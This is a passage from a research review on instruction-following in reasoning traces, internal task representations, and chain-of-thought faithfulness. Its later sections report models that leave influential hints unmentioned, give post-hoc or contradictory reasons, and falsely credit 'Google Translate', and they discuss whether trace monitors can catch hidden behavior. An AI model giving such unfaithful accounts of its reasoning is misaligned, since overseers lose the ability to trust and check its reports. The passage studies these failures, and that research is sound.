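Almost all of the remaining probability went to a stock opening. The table shows first-word probabilities from a related test, averaged over four conditions (capitals, leetspeak, Spanish and leaving out a word).

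| First word of the trace | Qwen3-32B, no instruction | Qwen3-32B, instruction | OLMo, no instruction | OLMo, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay" | 99.89% | 99.40% | 99.52% | 98.48% |
| "Alright" | about 0.1% | 0.44% | about 0.5% | 1.29% |
| Anything else | under 0.01% | 0.16% | under 0.01% | 0.23% |

The instruction made other openings at least 16 times as likely, but both models still began almost every trace with "Okay". Once a trace has begun in ordinary English, the model may continue that way. Further experiments that varied the opening support this explanation for many of the tasks.

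GLM-5.2 opens its traces less uniformly and followed instructions far more often. Its most common opening, "The question", began 78% of traces without an instruction and 30% with one.

A stock opening like "Okay" can't explain every failure. Qwen3-32B also did badly on rules that this opening doesn't break, such as avoiding some other word or ending every sentence with a marker.

### Adding a demonstration

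Van Deventer and colleagues also gave four models an example of a compliant trace for a different question. They placed it either in the same message as the new question or in an earlier exchange, as though the model had written it. These are the average scores over the eight tasks.

| Model | Instruction only | Example in the same message | Example in an earlier exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 5% | 15% | 13% |
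| Qwen3-32B | 7% | 27% | 15% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.0% | 60% | 64.4% |

The example helped every model, but only GLM-5.2 complied more than half the time. Qwen3-32B gained the most, about 19 points, mostly on tasks that let it start with its usual "Okay". Its score rose from 6% to 59% for ending sentences with a marker and from 13% to 59% for avoiding first-person words. It never exceeded 5% on the capitals, leetspeak and Spanish tasks, which rule out that opening.

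Examples can also hurt performance. When GLM-5.2 had to leave out a given word, including an example in the same message lowered its score from 49% to 23%.

### Rules about content

A model's ability to follow formatting rules in its trace, such as writing in capitals or numbering sentences, is weak evidence of whether it can use a guideline. A model that can't write its trace in capitals could still begin "Okay, double negation cancels out" and solve the logical expression correctly. Training also favors using the guideline, because a correct rule helps the model reach the right answer and writing in capitals doesn't.

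Privacy rules are closer to content, since they restrict what the trace may mention. In one of Puerto and colleagues' tests, the model is given a secret that it may reveal only to users with the right password. It is told not to write the password anywhere and not to write the secret in the trace. Qwen3 14B kept the password out of 99.9% of its answers, but its score for traces was only 12%. The rule may be hard to follow because the obvious way to check a password is to write it down next to the correct one.

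The same model scored 89% for its traces after training on instructions about the format, style and type of reasoning, none of which mentioned privacy. Some of the ability to follow rules about form therefore seems to carry over to rules about content.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested whether models follow an unusual condition in a familiar problem. In the classic Fibonacci puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds and the population grows in the Fibonacci sequence, but in the altered version the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and gave the usual sequence. In another case, the prompt stated that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, and the model treated that as a typo.

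To separate understanding a condition from acting on it, the study used a language model to judge whether the start of each solution reflected the condition correctly. The last two columns below count only solutions that passed this check. The puzzles are the same with and without long reasoning. For DeepSeek, the comparison is between V3 and the reasoning model R1.

| Model | Understood, no long reasoning | Understood, long reasoning | Correct if understood, no long reasoning | Correct if understood, long reasoning |
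|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 96% | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 97% | 74% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 80% | 97% | 66% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 80% | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 94% | 70% | 69% |

With long reasoning, the Qwen3 models registered the condition more often but then solved the puzzle about half as often. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such effect, so long reasoning doesn't always cause it. The exact percentages are uncertain because the 80 puzzles are variations on only ten ideas. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

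Jang and colleagues also added a note saying that the question had no typing errors and that the model should follow it as written. On altered competition problems, three versions of this note raised Qwen3-32B's score from 33% to between 38% and 45%. The model had scored 75% on the original problems.

### Rules about method

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models failed at about the same point on the Tower of Hanoi and similar puzzles whether or not the prompt contained the full solution algorithm. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at eight disks, which takes 255 moves to solve.

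In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models explicit arithmetic procedures, with steps such as "add the last two results". Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Length alone could cause much of this drop, because a single slip spoils the answer. A model that carried out every step with 98.3% reliability would still get only about 20% of the 95-step problems right. Difficult arithmetic may also have contributed, since some of the numbers were enormous and accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division.

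The step counts are better evidence that models stopped following the procedure. When the procedure had 95 steps, traces more often contained too few. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the share of traces with exactly the right number of steps was 54 percentage points lower with 95 steps than with 5. The count is an imperfect measure, since GPT-OSS-120B often answered without writing out the steps.

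Models can also switch away from the method they are told to use. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), vision-language models had to follow a path through a picture. A written procedure told them to start at a given point and move along the visible connections. Despite these instructions, as the pictures became denser, the models stopped tracing the path step by step and tried to reconstruct it as a whole. When asked to write instructions for the task, they produced much the same procedure, so they already had the knowledge in the guideline.

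Short hints about method have done better than full procedures. In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), Liang, Sun and colleagues extracted general strategies, such as looking for symmetry or splitting a problem into cases, from solutions written by people and by models. They compared these hints with one worked example, chosen for its similarity to the problem. These are Qwen3-14B's scores on three sets of difficult mathematics problems, averaged over five runs.

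| Guidance in the prompt | HM-ReasoningBench | AIME 2025 | Apex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 70.7% | 11.0% |
| One worked example | 67.6% | 70.3% | 11.4% |
| Hints from human solutions | 69.4% | 72.7% | 13.5% |
| Hints from model solutions | 68.2% | 72.0% | 12.7% |
| Hints selected for the problem | 70.2% | 74.7% | 14.7% |

The worked example made almost no difference, as in the tests of Qwen2.5 on school mathematics. Hints helped on all three sets, but the gains were small. On AIME, the best hints added about 6 correct answers out of 150. A separate program selected those hints after learning from earlier trials which strategies tend to help on which problems, so their score reflects that selection as well as the benefit of having a written rule.

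A strategy that appears in correct solutions doesn't always help as a hint. In geometry, for example, hints to split a problem into cases tended to work better when they came from a model's solution, while hints about similar triangles worked better when they came from a person's.

Qwen3-14B also wrote shorter traces when given the selected hints, and Liang and colleagues found that correct solutions were much more likely than incorrect ones to carry out at least one of the hints. They take this as a sign that the model was using the hints. But a well-chosen hint names a method that solves the problem, so correct solutions would often contain that method even if the model had ignored the hint. A stronger test would count how often the same method appears in traces written without the hint.

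## What instructions and examples do inside the model

A prompt can tell a model to name a country's capital, or show it a few countries with their capitals. Both prompts can lead the model to answer "Cairo" for Egypt, whether or not they put it in the same internal state. To find out if they do, researchers record the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, then change some of them and see whether the answer changes.

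### How to find a task inside a model

Most language models process text in a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that every layer updates by adding to it. An *attention head* is a part of a layer that collects information from earlier tokens and adds it to the current token's vector. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 1,024 heads.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about the task itself. For antonyms, the method works like this:

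1. Give the model many prompts that each contain ten pairs of opposites and a new word. Keep the prompts it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token. Averaging removes most of what is specific to particular words and keeps what the prompts have in common.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the pairs no longer show the task.
3. Run the shuffled prompts again, each time replacing one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.
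4. Do the same for other tasks and pick the heads with the highest average scores. The sum of their average outputs for antonyms is the *function vector* for antonyms.

The researchers then add this vector to the model's internal state about a third of the way through the layers, while the model reads a prompt that doesn't show or name the task. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and French translation.

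| Prompt | GPT-J | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| New word only | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| New word only, plus function vector | 57.5% | 83.8% |
| Examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| Examples with shuffled answers, plus function vector | 90.8% | 96.5% |

GPT-J's function vectors came from 10 of its 448 attention heads. The antonym vector is the same for every word, so it can't contain each word's antonym. It also has much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that it triggers computation in later layers.

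The scores count only questions that the model gets right with ten intact examples, so the score with intact examples would be about 100%. Shuffling the answers therefore lowered GPT-J's score by about 60 points and Llama 2's by about 48. Random labels reduced performance far less in Min and colleagues' earlier experiments, where the model only had to choose from a short list of labels.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the heads that carry function vectors with "induction heads", which continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. According to a later summary in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), learning from a few examples depends mainly on the function-vector heads.

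### Separate heads for telling and showing

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to instructions. They had Llama-3.1-405B write instructions for about 50 simple tasks, such as "Map country names to their capitals". They replaced the shuffled examples with text that doesn't describe the task: random tokens, extracts from Wikipedia, or instructions for a different task.

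When the prompt contained only the question, instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Written instructions brought the instruction-tuned 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models to about 83% and 85%, so the vectors captured much, but not all, of the instructions' effect.

Davidson and colleagues then compared the 20 most important heads for instructions with the 20 most important for examples. The two lists shared 7 heads in the 3-billion-parameter models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Two random lists of 20 would share less than one head on average, so the overlap is well above chance, but most of the heads differ.

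Comparing only the top 20 heads may understate the overlap. The top heads for examples had average scores two to five times as high as those for instructions, so the effect of an instruction seems to be spread across more heads, and a list of 20 captures less of it.

Adding both vectors worked better than adding either alone in three of the four main models. Davidson and colleagues take this as support for putting both instructions and examples in a prompt. But adding the same vector twice sometimes did about as well, so part of the benefit came from adding a larger vector rather than from extra information.

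They also made mixed vectors, using one kind of prompt to find the heads and the other to record the heads' activity. Finding heads with instructions and recording their activity on example prompts mostly worked better than the reverse, but both mixtures did worse than vectors that used the same kind of prompt for both steps. They suggest that learning from examples is more basic to these models, while following instructions depends more on later training. In the OLMo-2 family, instruction vectors became more effective after training on sample responses and again after training on human preferences.

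However, OLMo-2's base model already scored 82% with the five written instructions that worked best for it, compared with 84% for the final version. The model could use instructions about as well before the extra training as after it, so the weaker vectors must capture only part of how it used them.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, tested the separation by switching heads off. They multiplied the output of every head in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by a number between 0 and 1. They tuned these numbers on five tasks to preserve accuracy with one kind of prompt and destroy it with the other, then tested the model on a sixth task. These are the results when the sixth task was turning singular nouns into plurals.

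| Setting of the dials | Accuracy with ten examples | Accuracy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 98% | 98% |
| Tuned to keep examples and lose instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Tuned to keep instructions and lose examples | 0% | 21% |

The separation worked well in only one direction. Accuracy held up on four of the six tasks when the dials preserved examples, and on three when they preserved instructions. The instruction prompts also contained one example, so this isn't a pure comparison of instructions and examples. The tuning searched for settings that break one kind of prompt, so it shows that the two can be separated, but not how separately they normally work.

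### A signal that both prompts share

Yang and colleagues (not the team that tested false steps in 40 examples) found heads that respond to both kinds of prompt. They used the *logit lens*, which translates a head's output into the words it makes more likely. With the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", the top words for one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include "cities" and "towns". The same head gives nearly the same words after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". For a question about who makes a product, it gives "companies".

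They call these *lexical task heads*, because the words describe the task and not the answer. For antonyms, the words include "opposite" and "reverse". A head qualifies if its top ten words include one from a prepared list in at least 10% of the prompts of one style. By this fairly loose standard, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical heads. The comparison covered 17 simple tasks and used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

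This is compatible with the small overlap that Davidson and colleagues found. The lexical heads and the top 20 function-vector heads are mostly different, so a model could have one signal that depends on the prompt's style and another that doesn't. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one study selected heads by their effect on the answer and the other by the meaning of their output.

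To test whether the lexical heads affect answers, Yang and colleagues recorded the heads' average outputs under prompts with either instructions or examples, then inserted them into a prompt that contained only "Japan:". Both kinds of output had similar effects, recovering between 10% and 90% of the model's normal performance depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have this effect, so the inserted signal was specific to the task.

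### Why one wording works and another fails

Accuracy on the same antonym questions varied up to fourfold between prompts. Yang and colleagues found that successful prompts activated more lexical heads than failed ones, and activated them more strongly. Adding examples had a similar effect. In 14 of 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active lexical heads or the strength of their output.

They then took prompts that had failed and replaced the lexical heads' outputs with averages from successful prompts. When they scaled these outputs up, some of the failed prompts produced correct answers, and other heads, which retrieve the answer, gave the correct word more often. Weak activation of the lexical heads could therefore be one reason a model registers an instruction but doesn't follow it, as happened with many of the rules for reasoning traces.

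A prompt can also activate the wrong task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". The Hwasong-6 example is ambiguous because North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country. This example strengthened the heads for countries and weakened those for companies.

In another test, the model had to pick the even number from a pair. It scored 94% when the examples fitted only that rule, and 0% when they also fitted "pick the first number". In the second case the examples supported both rules equally well, so the 0% is not really a failure of reasoning. The lexical signal is also less clear here, because the words for this task included "pair", "two" and "duo", which describe evenness only loosely.

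These experiments show that lexical heads can change an answer, but some of the experiments needed unnaturally strong signals. In one example, Yang and colleagues made a model switch from JavaScript to Python by multiplying the average output of its "Python" heads by six. At ten times the average, the model only repeated "Python".

### From one-word answers to worked solutions

Nearly all these tasks have a simple name and a one-word answer. The instructions name the task, such as "find the opposite", but don't explain how to work out the answer, and the examples show no steps. The experiments therefore test neither guidelines nor worked examples in the sense used here. It isn't clear that a guideline such as "double negation cancels out" would activate a lexical head.

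Yang and colleagues also tested three two-step tasks, such as finding the capital of the country where a park is located. Activating the lexical heads for both steps recovered 12% to 50% of performance, but the model gave its final answer without writing out the steps. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) argues that methods built for one-token answers can't be applied directly to few-shot chain of thought, where both the examples and the reply contain many tokens.

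Mathematics also seems to involve more of the model's attention heads. Nam and colleagues found that about 53% of heads helped with written solutions to mathematics problems, compared with 26% for syntax questions and 27% for common sense questions. A vector built from 20 heads would therefore probably miss more of what the model does in a long mathematics solution than in an answer about syntax or common sense.

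Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, traced few-shot chain of thought through a multi-step solution. They gave Llama-2 7B logic problems about invented creatures so it couldn't rely on remembered facts. In one problem, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model has to work out whether Max is bright. The prompt also included worked examples and "Let's think step by step".

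Researchers divided each solution into ten small operations, such as choosing the next fact, copying it, or drawing a conclusion from two facts. The attention heads they had identified for drawing conclusions could handle all ten operations, although the researchers had expected each type to have its own heads. The model kept more than 90% of its accuracy with only about 400 of its 1,024 heads.

At each step, several attention heads produced the next word of the solution in parallel, using different sources. Some got it from the question, and at the later reasoning steps some got it from what the model had already written. A few copied it from the worked examples, where the same invented name played a different role, so they lacked the right reasoning for the word. Heads that copied from the examples became rarer as the solution went on.

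The worked examples may still have served as a template. Dutta and colleagues found that at each step the model attended more to the corresponding step in the examples. But the examples made no clear difference to how well the model's internal state showed which creatures were related, at least where it showed this most clearly, so the model could apparently connect the facts in the question without examples.

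This evidence comes from one small, older model on one kind of puzzle, and the prompts contained no guideline. Newer work has looked for internal features that become active during reasoning, but *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites a warning from Ma and colleagues (2026) that many of these features may track the wording of a chain of thought instead of the reasoning itself.

### Why attention maps aren't enough

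An attention map shows how much weight each token gives to the tokens before it. Cheng and colleagues made such maps for Qwen2.5-7B, saw little attention on the worked examples, and concluded that the model largely ignored them. The maps can't establish that, because the weight is only part of what a head computes. The output of one head at token *i* is

output = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight on token *j* and vⱼ is a vector with the information the head reads from that token. With invented numbers, a token with 80% of the weight and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a token with 10% of the weight and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2.

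Such mismatches are common. Models often give very high attention weights to tokens with little meaning, such as the first token or a punctuation mark. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes this pattern across many types of model. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the first token's vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than the other tokens' vectors in the same head.

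But a heavily weighted token can still matter. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the first token's vector points away from those of meaningful tokens and so suppresses weak signals. Setting that vector to zero in a Llama model caused heads that had contributed little to add noise. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that heavily weighted parts of an image received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the output. In Gemma-4, however, a similar pattern affected the result.

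Low attention weights on worked examples can also be misleading because the examples contain many tokens. If 1,000 example tokens each received 0.05% of the attention, they would receive half of it in total, yet each would look blank on a color scale from 0 to 1, like the one Cheng and colleagues used. Averaging a map over all heads could also hide a few important ones. For example, GPT-J's function vectors come from ten heads, about 2% of its total, that attend mostly to the answers in the examples.

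Information from an example can also reach later tokens indirectly. Yang and colleagues summarize work by Bakalova and colleagues (2025) in which a model first gathers information about each example and then passes it on through the example's answer. A later token can use that information without attending to the rest of the example, so to find out whether the examples matter, researchers have to change or block them and check the output.

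## What this means for trusting a model's stated reasons

A model's *stated rationale* consists of the reasons it gives for an answer, either in its reasoning trace or in its reply. A rationale is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what actually determined the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) takes this graded definition from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who considered a strict pass-or-fail standard unrealistic. The paper adds that a rationale can be complete and correct without having caused the answer. To test faithfulness, researchers therefore have to change something and see what happens to the answer, as with attention maps, rather than only read the rationale.

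Suppose a prompt contains the rule that double negation cancels out, and the model quotes the rule and answers correctly. There are three different claims one could make about this:

- *The rationale mentions the guideline.* Anyone can check this by reading.
- *The guideline changed the answer.* Without it, the model would have answered differently, at least some of the time.
- *The guideline changed the answer for the reason stated.* The model cancelled the two "not"s because of the rule, and not because a longer prompt happened to make it write more steps.

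A model can quote a rule that made no difference, and it can use a rule without quoting it.

### LEAP's sample answers

Zhang and colleagues show pairs of answers to the same question, one with LEAP's principles in the prompt and one without. For several pairs, they highlight a principle and credit it with the improvement. One question lists eight musical instruments, four stoves and two lamps, and asks how many instruments there are. GPT-3.5-turbo answered 8 with the principles, but 14 without them because it also counted the stoves and lamps. Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement to "Focus on relevance", the principle that a response should relate directly to the user's query.

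The improved answer never mentions relevance. Both answers begin with the same plan, to identify the musical instruments on the list, but GPT-3.5-turbo carried it out correctly only in the improved one. The principle reads like advice on writing helpful replies and applies only loosely to leaving stoves out of the count. The principle also may not have been in the prompt. The paper attributes both it and the answer to GPT-3.5-turbo, but it appears word for word in the list of principles that GPT-4 wrote for this task.

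Repeated runs barely differed, so the pair does show that adding the whole list changed this answer, but not which principle mattered or whether other text would have had the same effect. Across the whole object-counting task, the principles corrected four answers and spoiled one, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini Pro did slightly worse on the task with principles than without them.

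A question about dates is an even weaker case. In it, May 6, 1992 was ten years ago, and the model has to give the date one week before today. Without the principles, the model took today to be May 16, 2002 instead of May 6, then correctly went back a week to May 9. The principle printed with this pair is to be careful when subtracting days, a step the model had already got right.

The rule about double negation is a better case. With the principles in the prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo went straight from "not not False" to "False", the shortcut the rule allows, instead of turning it into "not not True" as it had without them. The rule could well have caused this change, but one pair of answers isn't enough to establish that.

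Another pair of answers contains a plainly false rationale. The model had to find the error in a translation from German, and both answers give the correct translation "according to Google Translate". But LEAP only changes the prompt and gives the model no translation tool. The phrase probably came from the worked examples. If so, they led the model to misreport how it got the translation.

### Removing, reversing or replacing the guideline

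Researchers can test whether a guideline changed the answers by running many questions under several versions of the prompt. For object counting, the versions could look like this.

| Version | Guideline in the prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Count only the items that the question asks about. | |
| Removed | (none) | Whether the guideline made any difference |
| Replaced | Keep a bicycle chain clean and lightly oiled. | Whether any added text would have done the same |
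| Reversed | Count every item on the list, whatever the question asks about. | Whether the answers follow the guideline's meaning |

A model that follows the guideline should answer the question about instruments with 8 under the original version and 14 under the reversed one. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) calls such a test the decisive control. The test keeps the facts fixed, changes only the stated rule so that the correct answer changes, and adds runs with the rule deleted or shuffled. After training on pairs of situations that differed in one fact, the model in that paper answered both sides of new pairs correctly 98.7% of the time, up from 30%. The paper still doesn't call this rule-following, because the decisive control had not yet been run and the model might have learned a pattern without using the stated rule.

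One answer per version isn't enough, because a model may give different answers to the same prompt. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a formula that would also work for guidelines. Let p₁ be the share of correct answers with the guideline and p₀ the share without it. If p₁ is larger, then

R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

is the smallest share of the correct answers that must have depended on the guideline. With invented scores of 80% and 60%, R is 25%. The true share could be higher, since the guideline may also have contributed to answers that the model could have reached without it. For GPT-3.5-turbo on object counting, where LEAP's principles raised accuracy from 96.80% to 97.87%, R is only about 1%.

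Researchers can then compare R with how often the rationales cite the guideline as a reason. If at least 25% of the correct answers depended on the guideline but only 10% of their rationales cite it, then at least 15% of the rationales omit a real influence. The formula can't detect rationales that cite the guideline when it made no difference, so, as Bürger and colleagues point out, a model that always listed every possible influence would get a perfect score.

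The reversed guideline can expose this kind of false credit. These are the possible results for the question about instruments.

| | Answer changes to 14 | Answer stays at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale cites the reversed guideline | The model probably used it | The model cited it but didn't apply it |
| Rationale doesn't cite it | The model probably used it without saying so | No visible effect |

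Some guidelines may also have the opposite of their intended effect on answers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares answers with and without a cue in the prompt and has a separate category for cues that backfire.

Even a result in the top left cell doesn't fully establish the third claim, that the guideline worked for the reason stated. Establishing this claim also requires changing the written step where the model applies the guideline and checking whether the answer changes with it.

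### What corrupted examples leave open

Invalid worked examples in the prompt did surprisingly little harm, but the model could still have depended on the steps it wrote itself to reach the answer. When text-davinci-002 produced sound solutions after invalid examples, it hadn't copied their logic. This doesn't mean that its own written reasoning was just for show.

LaMDA apparently depended on its own reasoning steps, because worked examples improved its GSM8K score only when the steps came before the answer. To test this directly, researchers have to alter the steps the model itself has written.

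### Altering the model's own steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 solutions to each question, mostly three to six sentences long. In one test, they cut each solution off after every sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. In another, they replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake and let the model continue from there.

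If the answer stays the same when most of the steps are missing, the model had probably already reached it, and the remaining steps are *post-hoc* reasoning. The middle columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers intervened.

| Questions | Changed when cut short | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
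| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model often needed its steps on algebra questions, but on school science questions it almost always gave the same answer regardless of them. The results on LogiQA show that a model can depend on its steps without benefiting much from them.

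In one algebra problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The share who own at least four is therefore 7.2%, the correct answer. When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, its answer changed. The model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. The researchers describe this as picking the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer.

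Two more tests checked whether the steps helped in ways a reader couldn't see. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, much as Wei and colleagues had found with LaMDA. Rewording the steps made little difference, so the benefit probably didn't come from information hidden in the phrasing.

Reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's on seven of the eight sets. Models also depended less on their reasoning steps when sums had fewer numbers. This is probably because a more capable model can answer more questions without writing anything down. These models are from 2023, so the percentages don't carry over to current ones.

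The tests measure whether a model's answer depends on its written steps, which is only part of faithfulness. The answer can depend on those steps even when they leave out something else that influenced it. A model can also reach an answer early and then explain it accurately.

### Influences that models leave out

Turpin and colleagues (2023) used BBH tasks to test whether models' explanations leave out influences on their answers. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), they added features to few-shot prompts that favored certain answers, such as a pattern in the position of the correct option or an answer attributed to an expert. These features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models gave other reasons in their written explanations and didn't mention the features. Exemplars can therefore affect an answer without any sign of this in the explanation.

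Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind FGT, ran a similar test on reasoning models by inserting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young extended the test to 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another gave an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorized access to the answer key. When a model switched to the suggested option, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the trace acknowledged it. Models switched 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt.

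Young used two methods to judge whether a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for phrases about the hint, counted any match as an acknowledgment, and sent only the traces without a match to a panel of three models.

| Model | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
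|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

For hints that cited a professor, the rate was 53.9% by one method and 97.3% by the other. Much of that gap probably comes from traces that mention the professor without saying that the professor's opinion decided the answer. A trace can likewise mention a guideline without saying that the guideline decided the answer.

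R1's rate of 74.8% is nearly twice the earlier 39%. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient and the model may have been updated, so the figures are hard to compare across studies. They may also be somewhat too low. Each model answered only once with each prompt, so a switch to the suggested option for some other reason would count as unacknowledged use of the hint.

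Models mentioned hints much less often in their final replies than in their traces. A keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of replies, and for GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but replies that leave out most of the reasoning would produce the same gap. Either way, someone who sees only the reply misses most of the mentions.

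The closest evidence on guidelines comes from Cornish and Rogers, who tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. According to Young's summary, R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A correct guideline is a kind of helpful hint, so a model might often use one without mentioning it.

### Opposite questions with the same answer

Hints are artificial, but models also give unfaithful reasons on plainly worded questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite correct answers, such as "Did film A come out later than film B?" and "Did film B come out later than film A?"

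In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. By the same argument, the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked that question, the model usually answered no again. In the printed example, its stated reason was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In other pairs, models changed the facts, for example by giving the same film two release dates.

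The researchers collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the model leaned towards yes or no across that whole type of question, in the same direction as its errors.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% |
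| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short extended thinking | 0.04% |

Reasoning models did much better on this test. But a model can answer both questions consistently and still give the wrong reasons, so Arcuschin and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The last row therefore doesn't mean that 99.96% of Claude's rationales were faithful.

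The cause of the contradictions is also uncertain. Rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls, in which case its stated reasons would be its actual reasons, though based on inconsistent facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think a prior bias towards yes or no is more likely, partly because they could detect some of that bias inside the model before it began to reason.

### The measures in 2026

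By late 2026, researchers had many tests of faithfulness but no agreed standard for checking the tests themselves. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) treats the tests as proxies and examines whether training a model to do better on one also improves its results on others. It recommends using several tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the tests measure different notions of faithfulness and may miss computation that the model never writes out.

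*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether answers were right, so a correct answer isn't good evidence that the model's stated reasons are faithful. Model uncertainty did tend to be higher for answers that scored as more unfaithful, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a study from the same year in which models settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning. Lanham and colleagues had inferred the same behavior from truncated solutions, but the evidence in the 2026 study came from the models' internal activity.

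### When the task is too hard to do without writing

A good objection to much of this evidence is that picking the option a hint suggests takes no reasoning. The model can do that without using the trace, but it needs the trace to solve a hard enough problem.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through a model's written trace. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before producing a word. Results from the last layers can return to the first ones only as written text, so the trace works as the model's memory. People can usually understand the trace because models learn from human language.

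Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that the earlier failures came from tasks where the model didn't need its trace and could justify an answer it already had. Bürger and colleagues report that in the few experiments where the trace was clearly necessary, programs that read it to detect a given behavior were almost always right. Lanham and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the model relied most on its steps in algebra, where it did worst without them.

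Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument implies only that some of the reasoning must appear in the trace, not all of it.

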